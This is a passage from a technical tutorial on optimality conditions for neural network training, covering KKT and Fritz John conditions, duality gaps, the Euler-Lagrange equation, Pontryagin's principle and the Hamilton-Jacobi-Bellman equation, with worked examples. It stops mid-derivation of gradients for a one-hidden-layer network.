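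A zero constraint gradient is the simplest way for the KKT conditions to fail at a solution, but they can also fail when every constraint gradient is nonzero. Kuhn and Tucker's *Nonlinear Programming* gives the example of maximising x₁ (that is, minimising −x₁) subject to x₂ ≤ (1 − x₁)³, x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0. The feasible region narrows to a sharp point at (1, 0), which is the solution. The two active constraints have gradients (0, 1) and (0, −1) there, and no combination of these can balance the objective's horizontal gradient. To first order, the two constraints are x₂ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0, which would let the point move right along the axis, even though the actual region ends at x₁ = 1.

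The failure comes from how the constraints describe the region, even if the region is ordinary. The constraints x ≤ 0 and −x ≤ 0 also describe the set containing only 0. With these constraints, the stationarity condition is 1 + λ₁ − λ₂ = 0, which λ₁ = 0 and λ₂ = 1 satisfy.

**The Fritz John conditions.** In 1948 the mathematician Fritz John published a version that holds at every local minimum, with no assumption beyond smoothness. It puts a multiplier on the objective as well:

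λ₀∇f(x\*) + Σ λᵢ∇gᵢ(x\*) = 0,

where the sum runs over the active constraints, no multiplier is negative, and at least one isn't zero. Cottle points out that Karush's thesis already contained this theorem too.

For x² ≤ 0, the multipliers λ₀ = 0 and λ₁ = 1 satisfy the Fritz John conditions. But with λ₀ = 0 the objective drops out of the equation, so the same multipliers would work for any objective. *Practical Topics in Optimization* (2025) identifies this as the major drawback of the conditions. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Fritz John condition* warns that they can accept clearly bad points even when every function is linear. For example, the minimum of x₁ subject to x₂ ≤ 0, −x₂ ≤ 0 and −x₁ ≤ 0 is at (0, 0), but (5, 0) also satisfies the conditions, with λ₀ = 0 and a multiplier of 1 on each of the two constraints on x₂. The KKT conditions reject (5, 0) because the gradients of the active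 constraints there cannot balance the objective's gradient, (1, 0).

**Constraint qualifications.** A constraint qualification is an assumption that forces λ₀ to be positive. One can then divide the whole equation by λ₀ and recover the KKT conditions. The common ones are:

- **Linear independence (LICQ).** The gradients of the active inequalities and of the equalities at x\* are linearly independent, so none of them is a combination of the others.
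- **Mangasarian-Fromovitz (MFCQ).** The equality gradients are linearly independent, and some direction d has ∇gᵢ·d < 0 for every active inequality and ∇hⱼ·d = 0 for every equality. In other words, there is a way to move off all the active walls at once.
- **Slater's condition.** The inequality functions are convex, the equalities are linear, and some feasible point satisfies every inequality strictly.

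With only inequality constraints, the Mangasarian-Fromovitz condition rules out λ₀ = 0. If λ₀ were zero, then Σ λᵢ∇gᵢ = 0 with some λᵢ positive. In the dot product of this sum with d, every term with a positive λᵢ is negative and the rest are zero, so the total is negative. This contradicts the sum being zero.

The same argument covers Slater's condition. Let x̄ be the strictly feasible point and gᵢ an active constraint. A convex function never falls below its tangent, so 0 > gᵢ(x̄) ≥ ∇gᵢ(x\*)·(x̄ − x\*), and d = x̄ − x\* is a direction of the required kind. Slater's condition has the practical advantage that one can check it without knowing x\*.

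When all the constraints are linear, no constraint qualification is needed. The table shows the test results when the objective is x and the solution is x = 0.

| Constraints | LICQ | MFCQ | Multipliers at the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −x ≤ 0 | holds | holds | λ = 1 |
| −x ≤ 0 and −2x ≤ 0 | fails | holds | any non-negative pair with λ₁ + 2λ₂ = 1 |
| x ≤ 0 and −x ≤ 0 | fails | fails | any non-negative pair with λ₂ = 1 + λ₁ |
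| x² ≤ 0 | fails | fails | none |

Linear independence implies Mangasarian-Fromovitz and also makes the multipliers unique. Where it fails, the KKT conditions may still hold, but with more than one possible multiplier for an individual constraint, as in the two middle rows. A minimum can therefore still have multipliers when a qualification fails, but that qualification no longer guarantees them.

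### Convex problems and the duality gap

If f and every gᵢ are convex and every hⱼ is linear (possibly plus a constant), each KKT point is a global minimum. Let x\* be a KKT point with multipliers λ and ν, and let y be any other feasible point. Then

f(y) ≥ L(y) ≥ L(x\*) = f(x\*),

where L(y) is short for L(y, λ, ν). The inequality f(y) ≥ L(y) holds because y is feasible: each λᵢgᵢ(y) is zero or negative and each νⱼhⱼ(y) is zero. The equality L(x\*) = f(x\*) is complementary slackness. Neither of these uses convexity.

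The middle step, L(y) ≥ L(x\*), uses convexity. With the multipliers fixed, L is a sum of convex functions with non-negative weights plus linear terms, so it is convex in x. Since its gradient at x\* is zero, x\* is a global minimizer of L.

This middle step fails on the non-convex example, −x² on the interval from −1 to 2. At the bad local minimum x\* = −1, the multipliers give L(x) = −(x + 1)² − 1, so x\* maximizes L, and L(2) = −10 is far below L(−1) = −1. At the global minimum x\* = 2, the Lagrangian is −(x − 2)² − 4, which also has its maximum at x\*, so the proof fails there too, even though its conclusion is true.

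Weak duality is what survives without convexity. Fix any multipliers with λ ≥ 0, and let q(λ, ν) be the infimum of L over all x, feasible or not. For every feasible y,

q(λ, ν) ≤ L(y, λ, ν) ≤ f(y),

so q is a lower bound on the best feasible value. The largest such bound is the dual value d\*, and the best feasible value is the primal value p\*. The difference p\* − d\* is the duality gap, which is never negative. In the wall example, minimising (x − 2)² + λ(x − 1) over x gives q(λ) = λ − λ²/4. Its maximum is 1, at λ = 2, which equals the best feasible value, so the gap is zero. Anyone who doubts that x = 1 is optimal can check it from the single number λ = 2.

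For −x² with its two linear constraints, L goes to −∞ as x grows, whatever the multipliers. So d\* = −∞, and the dual tells us nothing. But the same interval is also the set where (x + 1)(x − 2) ≤ 0, a single quadratic constraint. With λ = 4/3 the Lagrangian becomes

−x² + (4/3)(x² − x − 2) = (x − 2)²/3 − 4,

which is never below −4. Since −x² reaches −4 at x = 2, that point is the global minimum, and this is a proof. Iancu (2025), in *Convex Duality and Optimality Conditions*, states the general fact: the gap is zero whenever the objective and the one inequality constraint are both quadratic and some point satisfies the constraint strictly. He calls it one of the rare cases of a zero gap in a non-convex problem. The KKT points are the same three under either description of the interval. Only the dual bound improves. Proofs that a trained network is globally optimal use dual bounds too, and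 their main difficulty is likewise to find a formulation with no gap.

Convexity alone doesn't guarantee a zero duality gap. Iancu minimises e^(−x) subject to x²/y ≤ 0, over pairs with y ≥ 1. The constraint forces x = 0, so p\* = 1. The Lagrangian is e^(−x) + λx²/y, and taking x large with y = x³ brings it arbitrarily close to zero for any λ ≥ 0. So d\* = 0 and the gap is 1. Slater's condition fails here because x²/y is never negative. When a convex problem satisfies Slater's condition and has a minimum, the gap is zero and some multipliers attain the bound.

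### Curvature along the constraints

As in unconstrained problems, second derivatives rule out some KKT points that are not minima. The test uses the Hessian of the Lagrangian, and only along directions that the constraints allow. For the problem of minimising x₁ on the unit circle, x₁² + x₂² = 1, Lee finds two KKT points: (−1, 0) with ν = ½, the global minimum, and (1, 0) with ν = −½, the global maximum. Because the objective is linear, the Hessian of the Lagrangian comes only from the constraint and equals 2ν times the identity matrix. The curvature along the circle, in the direction (0, 1), is therefore +1 at the minimum and −1 at the maximum.

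A KKT point is a strict local minimum if the Hessian of L has positive curvature in every nonzero direction d that satisfies ∇hⱼ·d = 0 for the equalities and ∇gᵢ·d = 0 for the active inequalities with positive multipliers. An active inequality with a zero multiplier doesn't hold the point in place, so it doesn't restrict the directions to test. If the gradients of the active constraints are linearly independent at a local minimum, the Hessian of L must have nonnegative curvature there in every direction perpendicular to all of those gradients.

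For −x² on [−1, 2], x = 0 fails these tests because no constraint is active there and the curvature is −2. At x = −1 and x = 2, the active constraint has a positive multiplier, which in one dimension leaves no directions to test, so both points pass, and both are local minima. As in the unconstrained case, the global minimum can only be identified by comparing values. The value is −1 at x = −1 and −4 at x = 2, so x = 2 is the global minimum.

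### Fitting a network under other error measures

A problem can also acquire constraints when someone rewrites a loss with kinks. The sum of absolute errors has kinks where an error crosses zero, and the maximum error has kinks where the worst example changes. Peiris, Sukhorukova and Ugon (2025), in *KKT-Based Optimality Conditions for Neural Network Approximation*, remove them with a standard device. Write mᵢ(θ) for the network's output on example i. Minimising the largest error is equivalent to minimising a new variable z subject to

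mᵢ(θ) − yᵢ ≤ z and yᵢ − mᵢ(θ) ≤ z for every example i.

If the activation function is smooth, the objective and constraints here are smooth too, but each example adds two constraints. For the sum of absolute errors, each example gets its own variable zᵢ, which bounds its absolute error, and the objective is the sum of the zᵢ. The KKT conditions are necessary at a local minimum only under a constraint qualification. The Mangasarian-Fromovitz qualification always holds in this setting, because raising every z slightly makes all the constraints hold strictly.

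**Maximum error.** By complementary slackness, only the examples with the largest error can have positive multipliers. Stationarity in z makes those multipliers add up to 1. Stationarity in the parameters requires the sum of the gradients ∇mᵢ over the worst overshoots, weighted by the multipliers, to equal the corresponding sum over the worst undershoots.

For the model w·x and two examples, input 1 with correct output 1 and input 2 with correct output 0, the largest absolute error is smallest at w = ⅓. The model's output is then ⅔ too low on the first example and ⅔ too high on the second. The gradients of the output with respect to w are 1 and 2. The multipliers must sum to 1 and balance these gradients, so they are ⅔ and ⅓, which gives (⅔)·1 = (⅓)·2.

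Peiris and colleagues also say that for a network with no hidden layer, the overshoots and undershoots each carry half the total weight. That would follow if the model added a free constant to its output, since the output's derivative with respect to that constant would be 1 on every example. In their networks the constant is inside the activation function, so the derivative varies from example to example. The two weights are therefore not equal in general, and the version of the condition they build on an equal split, in which two convex sets of gradients overlap, does not hold in general either. The multiplier equations are safer because they don't assume an equal split.

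When training minimizes the sum of absolute errors, each example with a nonzero error has a multiplier of exactly 1, however large the error. An example that the model fits exactly may contribute its gradient times any number between −1 and 1. In the same small problem, the best w is 0, which fits the second example exactly and undershoots on the first by 1. The first example contributes a gradient of 1, and the second balances it with half of its gradient of 2. If no example has zero error, the condition is simply that the gradients of all the overshoots add up to the same vector as the gradients of all the undershoots.

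Peiris and colleagues cover networks with at most one hidden layer and smooth activations, and leave ReLU for later work. They describe the conditions as necessary and write that "in general, they are not sufficient". For example, suppose a small network's output is a·tanh(w·x), where tanh is a smooth S-shaped function with tanh(0) = 0. At a = w = 0 the output gradient is zero on every example, so the conditions for both error measures hold for any data. For a single example with input 1 and correct output 1, the error at that point is 1, while a = w = 1 reduces it to 0.24. This is the same false candidate as the saddle point of the two-weight model, and changing the error measure doesn't remove it.

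The maximum-error problem is easier when the network has no hidden layer and its activation function is increasing, because bisection can then solve it globally. Each step fixes a value of z and checks whether any weights keep all the errors within it, which means checking whether a set of linear inequalities in the weights has a solution. The next step lowers z if such weights exist and raises it if they don't.

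### Training with multipliers

For larger networks, the usual practice is to add each constraint to the loss with a fixed coefficient. In the wall example this means minimising (x − 2)² + c(x − 1), whose minimum is at 2 − c/2. It lands on the wall only if c = 2, so choosing the coefficient amounts to guessing the multiplier. *Position* recommends solving the constrained problem directly, and illustrates this with Lagrangian methods, in which the coefficients become multipliers that adapt during training. A basic version repeats two updates:

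new x = x − η × (gradient of L with respect to x),

new λᵢ = the larger of 0 and λᵢ + η·gᵢ(x).

The multiplier grows while x violates the constraint and shrinks towards zero while x satisfies it strictly. With a small learning rate, the updates in the wall example settle at x = 1 and λ = 2.

These updates leave a point unchanged exactly when it is a KKT point. If x doesn't move, stationarity holds. If λᵢ doesn't move, either gᵢ(x) = 0, or gᵢ(x) is negative and λᵢ is 0, so feasibility and complementary slackness hold. The method can therefore stop at a KKT point that is not a local minimum, just as gradient descent can stop at a saddle point.

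Gradient descent on x with gradient ascent on the multiplier can also miss a true minimum. When the updates for −x² with the constraint x ≤ 2 start at x = 1.99, with the correct multiplier of 4 and a learning rate of 0.1, the distance from the global minimum at x = 2 grows from 0.01 to 0.012 and then to 0.0143. This happens because the Lagrangian curves downwards in x, so descent moves away from its peak. Augmented Lagrangian methods add a penalty on the squared violation, which can supply the missing upward curvature near such a point.

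## The Euler-Lagrange equation when the unknown is a function

So far the unknown has been a list of numbers. In some problems it is a whole function, such as the path that the parameters follow during training, or the best prediction for every possible input. The thing to minimise is then a functional, a rule that assigns a number to a whole function. A simple one is

J[x] = ∫₀¹ x′(t)² dt,

where x(t) is a path and x′(t) is its slope. Among the paths that start at x = 0 and reach x = 1 at t = 1, the straight line x = t has J = 1 and the curve x = t² has J = 4/3. The Euler-Lagrange equation plays the part of the zero-gradient test for such problems.

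### Deriving the equation

Take the general functional J[x] = ∫₀ᵀ F(t, x, x′) dt, with both ends of the path fixed, and suppose that x(t) minimises it. Choose any smooth function v(t) that is zero at both ends, and add a small multiple of it to the path. Then φ(ε) = J[x + εv] is an ordinary function of one number with a minimum at ε = 0, so φ′(0) = 0. Differentiating under the integral gives

∫₀ᵀ (∂F/∂x · v + ∂F/∂x′ · v′) dt = 0.

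Integration by parts moves the derivative off v′:

[∂F/∂x′ · v]₀ᵀ + ∫₀ᵀ (∂F/∂x − d/dt ∂F/∂x′) · v dt = 0.

The first term vanishes because v is zero at both ends. The integral must therefore be zero for every v. If the bracket were positive around some time t, a v with a small positive bump there and zero elsewhere would make the integral positive. So the bracket is zero throughout, which is the Euler-Lagrange equation:

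d/dt (∂F/∂x′) = ∂F/∂x.

For F = x′², the Euler-Lagrange equation is 2x″ = 0, so the only candidate is the straight line. A path with several components has one such equation for each component.

The equation usually involves x″, so its solutions contain two free constants, which are determined by two boundary conditions. Fixing both ends of the path gives both conditions. If the right end is free, v(T) can take any value, and the boundary term vanishes for every value only if ∂F/∂x′ = 0 at T. This is called the natural boundary condition. For F = x′² with a free right end, it requires x′(T) = 0, and the solution is a constant path.

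### A solution that is not a minimum

Consider

J[x] = ∫₀ᵀ (x′² − x²) dt, with x(0) = x(T) = 0.

The Euler-Lagrange equation is x″ = −x. The path x = 0 satisfies it, with J = 0. Let T = 4 and try x = ε sin(πt/4). The integral of x′² is about 1.23ε² and the integral of x² is 2ε², so J is about −0.77ε². This is negative for every nonzero ε, however small, so x = 0 is not even a local minimum. J has no minimum at all, because it decreases without bound as ε grows.

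For T = 3 the corresponding path, ε sin(πt/3), gives +0.14ε². So whether x = 0 is a minimum depends on the length of the interval, although the Euler-Lagrange equation is the same for both lengths.

The second derivative of φ explains why. A minimum needs φ″(0) ≥ 0 for every v, that is,

∫₀ᵀ (∂²F/∂x² · v² + 2 ∂²F/∂x∂x′ · v v′ + ∂²F/∂x′² · v′²) dt ≥ 0.

**The Legendre condition.** A tiny perturbation v can still have a steep slope if it oscillates fast enough. For such a v the last term outweighs the others, so at a minimum ∂²F/∂x′² can't be negative anywhere along the path. Here it equals 2, so x = 0 satisfies the condition for every T. The condition applies at each moment separately, so it doesn't depend on the length of the interval.

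The **Jacobi condition** tests whether slow perturbations can make the second-derivative integral negative over a long interval. We solve the Euler-Lagrange equation of that integral, which in this example is u″ = −u, with u(0) = 0 and u′(0) = 1. A later time at which u returns to zero is a conjugate point. If ∂²F/∂x′² is positive along the path, a minimum can't have a conjugate point strictly before T. Here u = sin t, which returns to zero at t = π, so x = 0 stops being a minimum once T exceeds π.

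The solutions a·sin t are all zero at t = 0, where they have different slopes, and they meet again at t = π. Similarly, great circles through the north pole of a globe leave it in different directions and meet again at the south pole, and an arc longer than half the circumference isn't the shortest route between its endpoints.

For T below π, x = 0 is the global minimum, and a short calculation proves it. Pick a small δ > 0 with T + δ < π, and write c(t) for the cotangent of t + δ, which is finite on the whole interval. Since c′ = −(1 + c²),

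x′² − x² = (x′ − c·x)² + d/dt (c·x²).

The last term integrates to zero because x is zero at both ends. The remaining term is the integral of a square, so J can't be negative. For T > π, the cotangent becomes infinite somewhere inside the interval, so this argument fails.

If ∂²F/∂x′² is strictly positive and there is no conjugate point up to and including T, the classical theory guarantees that x is a minimum among paths close to it in both value and slope. Closeness in value alone is not enough. For F = x′² − x′⁴, the path x = 0 passes the strict versions of both tests, but a fine zigzag with slopes of +2 and −2 stays as close to zero as we like and contributes 4 − 16 = −12 per unit of time, compared with 0 for the path x = 0.

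### Convex integrands

Suppose that, at each t, F is convex in x and x′ jointly, and that x satisfies the Euler-Lagrange equation and its boundary conditions. Let y be any other allowed path. A convex function never falls below its tangent, so at every moment

F(t, y, y′) ≥ F(t, x, x′) + ∂F/∂x · (y − x) + ∂F/∂x′ · (y′ − x′),

with the derivatives taken along x. Integrate this over t, and integrate the last term by parts as before. The Euler-Lagrange equation cancels everything under the integral except F. The boundary term ∂F/∂x′ · (y − x) is zero at a fixed end because y = x there, and zero at a free end by the natural condition. So J[y] ≥ J[x], and x is a global minimum.

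This proof requires the integrand to be convex in x and x′ jointly. The integrand x′² − x² is convex in x′ for each x, which is enough for Legendre's condition but not here. Joint convexity isn't necessary for a minimum, though, and the same integrand with T < π is a counterexample.

Pappert (2025), in *The Field Equations of Penalized non-Parametric Regression*, applies the equation to a model that can be any smooth function g, with a penalty on steep slopes. He gives the Euler-Lagrange theorem with natural boundary conditions, remarks that it doesn't assure a minimum, and quotes joint convexity as the condition that does. In one dimension, with inputs spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1 and m(x) standing for the average correct output at x, training minimises

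∫₀¹ [(g − m)² + λg′²] dx.

The equation is λg″ = g − m, with g′ = 0 at both ends. Without the penalty it reduces to g = m, the usual result that squared error is smallest when the model predicts the average. For m = cos(πx) and λ = 0.1, the solution is 0.50·cos(πx), so the penalty halves the curve. The integrand is jointly convex, so this is the global minimum. (Things go wrong if the integrand itself is learned from data, because a constant integrand makes every path a solution, a degenerate solution that a later section treats.)

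### A training run as a path

In Vastola, Gershman and Rajan (2025), *Gradient Descent as Loss Landscape Navigation*, the unknown function is the training run itself. Their question is which path θ(t) through parameter space is best, if both high loss and fast movement are costly. The simplest version of their objective is

J = ∫₀^∞ [θ′²/(2η) + k·L(θ)] e^(−γt) dt,

where η is a learning rate, k sets the weight of the loss, and γ is a discount rate that makes distant costs count for less. The Euler-Lagrange equation is

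θ″ − γθ′ = ηk∇L(θ).

When γ is large, θ″ is negligible and the equation reduces to θ′ = −(ηk/γ)∇L, which is gradient descent in continuous time. For smaller γ the path has inertia, which Vastola and colleagues interpret as an explanation of momentum, the common practice of averaging recent gradients.

The signs are the opposite of those in ordinary momentum, where the acceleration points downhill and friction slows the parameters. In this equation the acceleration points uphill and the discount term amplifies the speed, so a path with a slightly wrong initial velocity diverges.

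**The quadratic loss.** Set η = k = γ = 1 and L = θ², and start at θ = 1. The equation becomes θ″ − θ′ = 2θ, and its solutions are

θ(t) = c·e^(2t) + (1 − c)·e^(−t)

for any number c. They all start at 1 and all satisfy the Euler-Lagrange equation. Starting at rest, for example, means c = ⅓, and the path then moves away from the minimum at once, reaching 2.7 at t = 1.

To choose between them we need the cost. Up to time T it is

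c²(e^(3T) − 1) + ½(1 − c)²(1 − e^(−3T)).

With c = 0, the objective approaches ½ as T grows. With c = 0.001, it is 3.8 by T = 5 and about 10.7 million by T = 10. Only the purely decaying path keeps the objective finite over an infinite run, so c must be 0.

The convexity proof needs the boundary term to vanish as well as a jointly convex integrand. The integrand here is jointly convex and every value of c solves the equation, but the boundary term doesn't vanish for the growing solutions, because ∂F/∂θ′ = e^(−t)θ′ grows like e^t, so the proof doesn't cover them. If the run stops at T = 1 with a free end, the natural condition θ′(1) = 0 selects c = 0.024, which also minimises the cost formula. The right solution for a finite run therefore contains a little of the growing part, as Vastola and colleagues also note.

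For a general quadratic loss with curvature h, the decaying part shrinks at the rate √(γ²/4 + ηkh) − γ/2. Following it for a time Δt gives a learning rule with three limits:

- For large Δt the rule jumps straight to the minimum, which is Newton's method.
- For small Δt and large γ it is gradient descent, and a direction with four times the curvature converges four times as fast.
- For small Δt and γ = 0 it is a rule that they call ballistic, which divides the gradient by the square root of the curvature. A direction with four times the curvature then converges only twice as fast.

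The ballistic rule generally beat SGD on small image classifiers for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, and did as well as or worse than Adam, the standard adaptive optimiser. These results are little evidence for or against the derivation, because the Hessian took too much computation and the experiments replaced it with a running average of squared gradients, which is nearly what Adam does.

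**The double well.** These rules assume a loss with positive curvature. Vastola and colleagues also consider a loss with two valleys,

L(θ₁, θ₂) = (θ₁² − 1)² + θ₂² − θ₁/2,

with η = k = 1 and γ = 0.1. Its global minimum is at θ₁ = 1.06, where the loss is −0.51, and there is a bad local minimum at θ₁ = −0.93, where it is 0.48. Gradient descent started in the shallow valley ends at its bottom. Their best path crosses to the deeper one, and the loss rises on the way, since the path has to climb the ridge between them.

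Resting forever at the bottom of the shallow valley satisfies the Euler-Lagrange equation too. There θ″, θ′ and ∇L are all zero, so both sides are zero. The same is true of every stationary point of the loss, including the top of the ridge, so all the false candidates of the gradient test reappear as constant paths. (The integral of x′² − x² from earlier is exactly this situation. Up to a factor of two, it is their objective without discounting, for a learner sitting on top of the hill L = −θ²/2.)

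At γ = 0.1, crossing to the deeper valley has a lower cost than resting in the shallow one. Let V be the loss minus its global minimum, so that staying at the best point has zero cost. Resting in the shallow valley has a cost of 9.98, the integral of 0.998·e^(−0.1t). For crossing, the inequality θ′²/2 + V ≥ √(2V)·θ′ shows that the lowest-cost undiscounted path moves at speed √(2V). Its cost is the integral of √(2V) between the two valleys, which is 2.7. Discounting can only reduce the cost of a given path, so the best crossing at γ = 0.1 costs less than 3. The lowest-cost undiscounted path leaves the shallow minimum at a speed of 1.4, even though the gradient there is zero and gradient descent wouldn't move.

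In an appendix, Vastola and colleagues list three gaps between the Euler-Lagrange equation and the problem they want to solve:

- A path that satisfies the equation may not be a local minimum of J.
- A local minimum of J may not be a global one.
- The endpoint θ(T), which the equation takes as given, may not be where the best path goes.

Their remedy is to solve the equation for many different endpoints and keep the solution with the smallest J. This replaces a search over all paths with a search over points in parameter space.

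That reduces the problem, but it closes only the third gap unless each inner solution is known to be the best path to its endpoint. Convexity guarantees this for a quadratic loss. For a neural network, the outer search has one dimension per parameter, as many as the original training problem. In their double-well computation, they fixed both ends of the path and adjusted the points in between by gradient descent, so the endpoint was chosen in advance.

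### Layers as time

In optimal control, the branch of mathematics that deals with steering a system over time, the unknown is also a function. E, Han and Li (2018), in *A Mean-Field Optimal Control Formulation of Deep Learning*, apply it to the inside of a network. A residual network computes

x_(t+1) = x_t + f(x_t, θ_t),

where x_t is the output of layer t and θ_t is that layer's weights. With many layers that each change x only a little, this is close to the differential equation x′ = f(x, θ_t), in which t is depth rather than training time. Training then means choosing the function θ_t so that the final state x_T has a low loss Φ(x_T), plus any running cost R(θ_t) on the weights.

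**Pontryagin's principle.** The necessary condition for this problem is due to Lev Pontryagin and his collaborators. Define a second quantity p_t, the costate, which starts at the output as p_T = −∇Φ(x_T) and runs backwards through the layers. It measures how much a small change in x_t would lower the final loss. Define also the Hamiltonian (no relation to the Hessian),

H(x, p, θ) = p·f(x, θ) − R(θ),

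with p′ = −∂H/∂x. At an optimal solution, the weights θ_t maximise H at every depth, averaged over the training examples.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Principle Based Algorithms for Deep Learning*, compare Pontryagin's principle with the KKT conditions. The differential equation is the constraint and the costate is its multiplier. But Pontryagin's principle requires the weights of each layer to maximize the Hamiltonian H globally, whereas a first-order condition requires only a zero gradient.

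This extra strength rules out some familiar false candidates. For example, consider the network x′ = a·tanh(w·x) with depth 1, input 1, correct output 2 and weights between −1 and 1. With a = w = 0 at every depth, the output is 1 and the gradient is zero, so the point passes the ordinary test. The costate there is 1, so H = a·tanh(w), which is 0 at the candidate but 0.76 at a = w = 1. The candidate doesn't maximize H, so it fails Pontryagin's principle. Using a = w = 1 throughout gives an output of 1.88 and cuts the loss ½(x − 2)² from 0.5 to 0.007. The zigzag example fails in the same way if we treat the slope as the control.

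Pontryagin's principle is necessary but not sufficient for optimality. Let x′ = θ, with θ between −1 and 1, start at x = 0, and let the final loss after depth 1 be (x² − 1)². The control θ = 0 keeps x at 0 and gives a loss of 1. The slope of the final loss at x = 0 is zero, so the costate is zero at every depth, H is zero for every θ, and θ = 0 satisfies the principle. But the control θ = 1 reaches x = 1 and gives a loss of 0.

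Another limitation is that the principle can fail for real networks, which have separate layers instead of a continuous depth. Li and colleagues point to known counterexamples in which the discrete version fails at a true optimum, but expect it to hold approximately when each layer changes x only a little. It fails, for example, in a one-layer network with output θ, loss ½θ², and allowed weights −1 and 2. The best choice is −1, but the costate there is 1, so H = θ, which is higher at 2. The proof of the principle changes the control over a vanishingly short stretch of depth, which is impossible with a single layer.

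Their training algorithm repeatedly runs the network forwards, runs the costate backwards, and then maximises H separately in each layer. The basic algorithm tends to diverge, because large changes in the weights make the computed states and costates wrong. They add penalties for these errors, much like the augmented Lagrangian methods of the previous section, and prove that the result converges to solutions of a slightly weakened principle. These solutions are guaranteed to satisfy only a necessary condition for optimality, as with gradient descent. Replacing the maximisation with a small gradient step on H turns the basic algorithm into exactly gradient descent with backpropagation.

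In their experiments with a 20-layer network learning the sine function from all-zero weights, the method escaped a flat region near a saddle point where gradient methods stalled. On MNIST, it made faster early progress per pass through the data but was slower in running time, because the maximisation step required a lot of computation and ran on an ordinary processor.

**The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation.** To get a sufficient condition, one has to know the best achievable cost from every starting point, not just along one path. Call this cost W(θ), the value function. For the training-run objective of Vastola and colleagues, with one parameter and η = k = 1, compare W now with W a moment later. Over a short time dt, moving at speed u costs (u²/2 + V)dt and leads to a point whose value is W + W′u·dt, discounted by 1 − γdt. The best u is −W′, and the terms of order dt give

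γW = V − ½W′².

This is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman (HJB) equation for the problem. For V = θ² and γ = 1, the solution is W = ½θ², which at θ = 1 equals the cost of ½ found earlier. The best velocity is −θ, which gives the decaying path. A solution of the HJB equation gives the best velocity at every point, whereas the Euler-Lagrange equation and Pontryagin's principle describe single paths.

A function W doesn't have to solve the equation exactly to be useful. If W is bounded and

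γW + ½W′² ≤ V

at every θ, then no path from θ₀ can cost less than W(θ₀). To see this, note that the derivative of W(θ(t))·e^(−γt) is (W′θ′ − γW)e^(−γt). Since W′θ′ ≥ −½θ′² − ½W′², this is at least −(½θ′² + V)e^(−γt), and integrating over time gives the bound.

This settles whether resting in the double well's shallow valley is globally optimal, which the Euler-Lagrange equation leaves open. When γ is raised from 0.1 to 1, resting there has an objective value of 0.998. Let W equal 0.998 for θ₁ up to −0.6, fall with slope −½ until −0.4, then fall with slope −1 until it reaches zero near 0.5, and stay at zero beyond that. W satisfies the inequality everywhere and equals 0.998 at the shallow minimum, so no path from there has a lower objective value than resting. W is a certificate, a checkable quantity that proves a solution globally optimal.

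Without discounting, minimising J amounts to requiring the path to end at the global minimum of the loss, because J is infinite for a path that comes to rest anywhere else. Vastola and colleagues' derivation makes this claim, but it can fail under heavy discounting. The best path can then stay in a bad local minimum, because the gain from leaving comes too late to outweigh the climb.

E, Han and Li proved the corresponding theorem for networks. The state in their value function is the whole distribution of inputs and targets, because all examples share the same weights. They show that the value function is the unique solution of an HJB equation and that solving this equation yields optimal weights, which makes it a necessary and sufficient condition. Textbook versions, such as the one in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), assume that the value function W is differentiable,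 but it often isn't. For example, W has a kink at a starting point midway between two equally good destinations. E, Han and Li therefore use viscosity solutions, a weaker kind of solution that allows kinks.

To get this completeness, one must in principle solve the equation over the entire space of states. A table of W with 100 values per dimension has 10,000 entries for two dimensions and 10²⁰ for ten, and a distribution of inputs has infinitely many dimensions. E and colleagues describe Pontryagin's principle as the local counterpart, which follows one trajectory of the HJB equation and can be handled in practice. They also prove that Pontryagin's conditions have only one solution when the depth T is small enough and the Hamiltonian curves downward strongly enough in the weights. If an optimum exists, it must be that solution, so the necessary condition becomes sufficient, though the theorem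 gives no reason to expect this for deep networks.

### Work since 2018

Liu, Chen and Theodorou (2025), in *Optimal Control Theoretic Neural Optimizer*, start from the Bellman equation, the layer-by-layer version of the HJB equation. In it, the best cost from layer k onward equals the smallest sum of that layer's own cost and the best cost from layer k + 1 onward. They prove that expanding this equation to first order around the current weights, with a quadratic penalty on changing them, reproduces backpropagation and gradient descent with weight decay. Keeping the second-order terms gives a new optimiser in which each layer's update also responds to how updates to earlier layers have shifted its input. They report that it is more robust and efficient than existing methods. But these expansions use only information near the current weights, so the resulting methods lose the Bellman equation's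 global guarantee.

*A First-Order Mean Field Control Analysis of Transformer Layers under Cross-Entropy Training* (Huan and Yuan, 2026) derives Pontryagin's condition for transformers trained with the usual cross-entropy loss. The costate at the last layer is built from the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot vector of the correct token, the same error signal used in backpropagation. For fixed weights, the paper shows that the error from replacing separate layers with a continuous depth shrinks in proportion to the step per layer. Its results on the stability of minimisers depend on added assumptions, such as a Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality, which the paper acknowledges don't follow from the architecture.

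Akman, Saldi and Yüksel (2026), in *An Optimal Control Approach to Transformer Training*, keep the global guarantee and solve the Bellman equation itself. The state is the distribution of token vectors, with each token's position attached to preserve their order, and the control is the set of weights in each layer. They prove that globally optimal weights exist if the allowed weights form a compact set, without assuming convexity or smoothness. Because the continuous problem takes too much computation to solve, they round the token vectors, the distributions and the weights to finite grids, and prove that the best solution on the grids approaches the true optimum as the grids become finer.

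The grids are the obstacle to using this method at scale. A layer with only 20 weights, each rounded to one of four values, has about 10¹² possible settings, and a plain search would have to compare them all at every state. So far, the method proves that global training is possible in principle, and its numerical examples are small.

The guarantee does have a theoretical use, as Akman, Feldman Starosta and colleagues (2026) show in *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* They construct a transformer with M + 1 layers and one attention head per layer that approximates the best prediction of the next token from the last M tokens. For data generated by a hidden process with a memory of N steps, they show that the error from ignoring earlier tokens shrinks exponentially in M/N, under assumptions about how quickly the process forgets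 its past. The construction shows only that good weights exist. Their training method finds near-optimal weights, so the trained transformer predicts about as well as the constructed one. Convergence to a stationary point would not be enough to support that conclusion.

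## Why neural networks have so many stationary points

So far, each false candidate has appeared in a small function or model. In neural networks of any size, many of them follow from the architecture. Take a network with one hidden layer of m neurons and no biases (added constants):

f(x) = v₁σ(w₁·x) + … + v_mσ(w_m·x).

Neuron i has input weights wᵢ and an output weight vᵢ, and σ is the activation function. Let rₖ = f(xₖ) − yₖ be the error on example k, and let the loss be ½Σrₖ². The chain rule gives

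∂L/∂vᵢ = Σₖ rₖσ(wᵢ·xₖ),

∂L/∂wᵢ = vᵢ Σₖ rₖσ′(wᵢ·xₖ)xₖ.
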